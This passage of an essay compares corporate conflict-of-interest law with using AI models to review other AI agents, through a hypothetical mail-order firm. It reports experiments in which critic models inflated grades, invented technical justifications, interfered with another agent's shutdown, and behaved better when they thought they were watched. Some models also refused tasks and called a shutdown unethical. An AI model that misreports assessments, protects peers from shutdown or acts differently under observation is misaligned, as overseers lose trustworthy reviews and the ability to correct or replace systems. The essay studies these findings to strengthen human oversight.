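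The firm could avoid this by treating a standing permission as a separate decision that the engineer who answers the daily requests can't make alone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests sorting actions by risk, so that harmless ones proceed, risky ones need consent and some are never allowed. It also suggests keeping restore points so that people can undo mistakes. The reviewer might let the agent add indexes without asking but not delete customer records, and have the permission expire after a month unless she renews it. When deciding whether to renew it, she could examine a month of unsupervised changes, which is better evidence than she had when the agent first asked.

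## Tests of AI systems as the substitute reviewer

The mail-order firm's engineer has time to study a decision about replacing the agent, but she can't read every change the agent makes to the payment code, so the firm may ask a second AI model to read the code for her. Anthropic already does something similar in Claude Code, where an automated check now handles most of the permission requests that users used to answer. The cheapest second model would be another copy of the agent.

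Critics of the conflict-of-interest analogy think that having one AI system review another defeats the purpose of the rule. A company would gain little if the manager's twin brother approved the purchase of the manager's field. Similarly, a reviewing model might be lenient towards other AI systems or overlook the same faults as the agent, and then the firm would not get an independent review.

### The argument for AI directors

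Some writers on company law expect AI reviewers to be more independent than people. In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li proposes that AI systems serve as outside directors on company boards, with duties of care and loyalty. In her view, term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have failed to make boards truly independent.

Li also considers whether software can be a fiduciary. She borrows an argument from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. On this view, an artificial director qualifies if it achieves the law's aims for the role, whatever goes on inside it. Fiduciary law treats human trustees similarly, since their good motives do not excuse a conflict of interest.

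Resnick argues in *The Independence Illusion* that managers usually have a say in who joins the board, so directors tend to be people who get on well with managers. His main example is the payments company Block, whose board approved the $300 million purchase of a struggling music service owned by Jay-Z, a friend of Block's founder, Jack Dorsey. A court dismissed the stockholders' suit but called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision". Resnick argues that an AI director would have no friends on the board and no career to protect. He accepts that it might reflect its designers' biases, but he thinks engineers could find and correct those, which they couldn't do with a friendship.

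Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so neither proposal could take effect there unless the law changed. The mail-order firm can still use an AI reviewer.

Resnick's comparison leaves out the company that supplies the AI director. If managers choose the supplier, the supplier has the same reason to please them as a human director who owes them his seat. He is right that a model is easier to test than a director, but the claim that it has no relationships also needs testing, and Li herself warns of an "illusion of objectivity". She would have human and artificial directors work together, partly because the artificial ones would struggle with complex ethical dilemmas.

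### Sympathy and friendship among human reviewers

Delaware judges have often dealt with reviewers who had nothing to gain from a decision but resembled or liked the people they were reviewing. In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a stockholder sued a company's directors on the company's behalf. The board appointed two new directors as a committee to decide whether the suit should continue, and they recommended ending it. The Delaware Supreme Court worried that the two might think "there but for the grace of God go I", because they were judging fellow directors who had also appointed them.

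The court allowed such committees but required the company to prove that the committee was independent, had acted in good faith and had investigated properly. Even then, the judge could apply his own business judgment before ending the suit.

*In re Oracle* (2003) concerned a committee of two Stanford professors that investigated whether Oracle's chief executive and three other insiders had sold shares before bad news became public. One of the accused also taught at Stanford, another was a generous alumnus, and the chief executive had discussed making a large donation. Although the professors had tenure and no obvious stake in the result, the judge, Leo Strine, held that they had not proved their independence, because people care about colleagues and institutions as well as money.

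In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a stockholder alleged that the directors of Martha Stewart's company were her friends and moved in the same social circles. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors, holding that friendship alone was not enough to cast doubt on their independence. The stockholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk his reputation than his relationship with Stewart.

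Resnick finds no consistent principle in cases like these. He points out that in *Sandys v. Pincus* co-ownership of a private plane was enough to cast doubt on two directors' independence. But *Oracle* and *Beam* differ partly because of the burden of proof. In *Oracle* the professors had to show that they were independent, whereas in *Beam* the stockholder had to rebut a legal presumption that the directors were.

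*Beam*'s presumption of independence applies less strongly to an AI reviewer, because the AI has no reputation of its own to risk. The mail-order firm would do better to follow *Oracle* and ask for evidence that the reviewer is independent before relying on it.

### Experiments on models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers for something like the sympathy that worried the court in *Zapata*. Each model acted as a critic at an invented company, where an honest assessment would lead to another AI agent's shutdown.

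*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes two of the marking tasks. In one, the critic summarised a year of accounts and graded the other agent from A to C. The accounts showed steady losses, which earned a C under the company's guidelines, and a C meant shutdown. In the other, the critic marked 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that an honest total would fall below the pass mark.

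Nobody asked the critic to protect the other agent. The critic learned about their past work together from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. This record included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

All the models protected the other agent in some way, some by inflating its marks. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro worked out that accepting wrong answers would lift the agent above the pass mark, then invented technical reasons for accepting them. The models were most protective of partners they trusted, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

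The highest rates, up to 99%, include cases where a critic interfered directly with the shutdown, so they do not measure dishonest marking alone. Potter and colleagues assessed marking by how far the results moved from a baseline, which helps to distinguish ordinary mistakes from protection.

Some critics marked accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the marks when they thought nobody was. The firm would therefore learn little from spot checks that the reviewer knows about. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It refused to complete some tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. The firm would then know that it had no review.

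The replication covered five of the models and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less certain. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

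The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose his job if he scored badly. Across four models, the critics protected the employee about as much as they had protected the agent. The original researchers had suggested, among other explanations, that AI systems stick together, according to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026). This result is evidence against that explanation and fits better with another of their suggestions, a general aversion to harming others.

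Under that explanation, the reviewer would still be a poor judge of whether the mail-order firm should replace the agent, because it goes easy on anyone who might lose a job. The result also counts against Resnick's claim that AI systems lack relationships that could sway them, since a short record of past cooperation was enough to change the marks.

A sceptic could again blame the artificial scenarios. Kahn cites research from Google DeepMind in which models rarely schemed to save themselves once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of their goals. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told him her team's prompts contained no such language. She also said the team doesn't know why the models behave as they do, and role-play is among the possibilities.

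Models also differ. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown and found three patterns: overriding the instruction, refusing on moral grounds and complying fully. The firm could therefore test several reviewers and choose one that complies, though the result may not hold after an update. It should be wary of choosing a small model to save money, because the replication found more protection in the smaller models of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, although protection did not fall steadily as size increased.

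These experiments are mainly relevant to the decision to replace the agent, because a negative review there could get another system removed. If the reviewer rejects the payment code, the agent can rewrite it. With the code, the more likely problem is that both models miss the same fault.

### Errors that two models share

Suppose the agent misses 10% of the faults in its code, and a reviewing model would also miss 10% if it looked at the same code. If their errors are independent, both miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and each misses a share p, the probability is

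p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model misses 10% of faults (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.6 (ρ = 0.6), both models miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%, of faults. That is 64 out of 1,000 faults, compared with 10 if their misses were independent.

| Correlation of errors | Faults both miss | Share of the agent's misses the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
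| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

Adding more reviewers may not help. A correlation of 0.6 would arise, for example, if no model could detect 6.25% of the faults and each independently missed 4% of the rest. Adding a third such model would reduce the share of faults that all the reviewers miss from 6.4% to about 6.26%, and adding more could never reduce it below 6.25%. Three independent reviewers that each missed 10% of the faults would all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time.

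A human reviewer whose errors were independent of the agent's would do better than the second model if she caught more than 36% of the faults the agent missed. The testers Anthropic hired refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands during routine work, so a reviewer that inattentive would do worse than the model. An engineer with only a few cases to review and enough time might well do better.

How often real models make the same errors is harder to establish. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choice. In a set of 349 models tested mostly on ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

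That 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so putting it into the formula as a correlation would be a mistake. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve some code, two models that are both wrong would always give the same answer.

Another of Kim and colleagues' tests does give a correlation. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared each rating with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The true correlation between the models' errors may be lower, because if the person misjudged a résumé, two models that rated it correctly would both appear to be wrong. Rating résumés is also quite different from finding faults in code, so 0.6 is plausible for the example but is not an estimate for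 the mail-order firm.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how such similarity affects an AI judge. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much more they agree than their accuracy alone would predict. In the payment example, two independent reviewers would be both right or both wrong 82% of the time. If they matched 92.8% of the time, they would exceed that level by 10.8 points out of a possible 18, a similarity of 0.6. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

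Nine judge models then decided, without an answer key, whether other models had answered questions correctly. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time. When the researchers checked multiple-choice answers against a key, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

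Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that the similarity is the cause. Shared mistakes would produce the same pattern without favouritism, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overrated less accurate models, and it underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A reviewer weaker than the agent could therefore block some of the agent's best work.

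Both groups also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. All the models they tested are now old, so the correlation may be different today, and it is higher if the trend has continued.

### Remedies for a biased or similar reviewer

Starting a new conversation is the easiest remedy, and Khullar and colleagues' experiments suggest that it largely avoids self-attribution bias. But a reviewer that loads the agent's old notes may carry over the relationship, since Potter's critics could learn about a trusted partner from a stored memory. A copy of the agent also keeps all of the agent's blind spots, even in a new conversation.

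The firm could also hide who produced the work, which stopped the coding agents in *Value Leakage* from favouring their own side. But in *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) found a preference that doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the text. They showed models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by an AI model, and asked them to choose one. GPT-4 chose the one GPT-4 had written in almost 90% of cases. Research assistants, who also didn't know who wrote each one, preferred GPT-4's in only 28%.

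The result for summaries of scientific papers was less clear. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries in 77% of cases, but the human research assistants also favoured them in 60%, so some may have been better. The human comparison was small, and the researchers call it preliminary. They published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *AI–AI bias*.

A reviewing model choosing between the agent's proposal and an engineer's objection might therefore favor the agent for its prose style alone. The firm could ask both the agent and the engineer to submit only a table of prices and test results. It should also ask the reviewing model twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, because GPT-4 picked whichever product came first about three-quarters of the time.

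Hiding a score's consequences from the reviewer may matter more than hiding who wrote the answers. Potter's critics knew which score would lead to a shutdown. The mail-order firm could mix the agent's answers with the rival model's, have the reviewer mark them one by one without knowing the pass mark, and add up the totals itself, so that the reviewer couldn't deliberately push either model over the pass mark.

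Using another developer's model reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the smaller set, and about 7 points more often in the larger one. Models from different companies may also be nearly the same product. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though neither company had announced any connection.

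But using another developer's model as the reviewer helps with conflicts that the agent inherits from its own developer. If the agent's developer sells monitoring services, a reviewer from the same developer could share the agent's bias towards them, while a reviewer from another developer would not have that source of bias. The firm would have to avoid reviewers from a developer that sells a competing service and, for the replacement decision, from the maker of the rival model.

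OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Each company could gain from making its competitor look bad, so the findings are most convincing where they went against the tester's interest. For example, Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as its own models or better. A competitor's criticism is still useful if others can check it, just as a court can learn from an opposing party's evidence without letting that party decide the case.

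Song recommends monitoring what models write as they reason. In almost all the replication's transcripts where Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, it recognised a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. Reading the reviewer's reasoning might therefore expose some inflated marks. But GPT-4.1-mini classified the transcripts, so this evidence partly relies on an AI reviewer. Reasoning that looks innocent is also not always trustworthy, since some Claude models revised their giraffe estimates while promising to ignore the bet.

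The firm could also let a person decide with an AI system's help, as Li proposes for boards. This works best if the AI system looks for faults and doesn't recommend approval. Litvak's AI reviewers caught most of the planted errors, and a person can check a specific fault much faster than she could find it. A recommendation to approve is harder to check, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias.

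If AI reviewers tend to protect whatever they review, their objections deserve more weight than a lack of objections. Rogelberg reports that the researchers worry such reviewers may be reluctant to flag failures or recommend a shutdown. The engineer should therefore assume a short list of faults is incomplete and look for others herself, especially when deciding whether to replace a system.

### When nobody is neutral

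Courts allow several responses when every available reviewer has a conflict. A company without enough neutral directors can appoint new ones, as the boards in *Zapata* and *Oracle* did. It can also ask the disinterested stockholders to approve the deal, or go ahead and later try to persuade a judge that the deal was fair. When no other judge can hear a case, the rule of necessity allows a judge with a conflict to hear it.

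The United States Supreme Court applied that rule in *United States v. Will* (1980). Federal judges had sued over laws that cancelled pay rises for the judiciary in four successive years. Every federal judge, including the justices, had a stake in the outcome. The justices heard the case anyway and ruled for the judges on two of the four years.

Few of the mail-order firm's decisions meet that standard. The firm's owner can decide whether to replace the agent, much as stockholders can vote on a deal their directors can't approve. She can compare the monitoring service's price with competing quotes, which is close to what a judge does in a fairness review. Neither task comes up often enough to require an AI reviewer.

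The payment code is closer to a case of necessity, because the agent may write more of it than anyone can read. If the firm lets a similar model approve the code, it should treat the approval as a conflicted decision. It can release each change to a few customers first, keep the previous version ready to restore, and have the engineer examine a random sample of changes without telling either model which ones she will choose. She would then apply her own judgment after the model's review, as the judge in *Zapata* did after the committee's.
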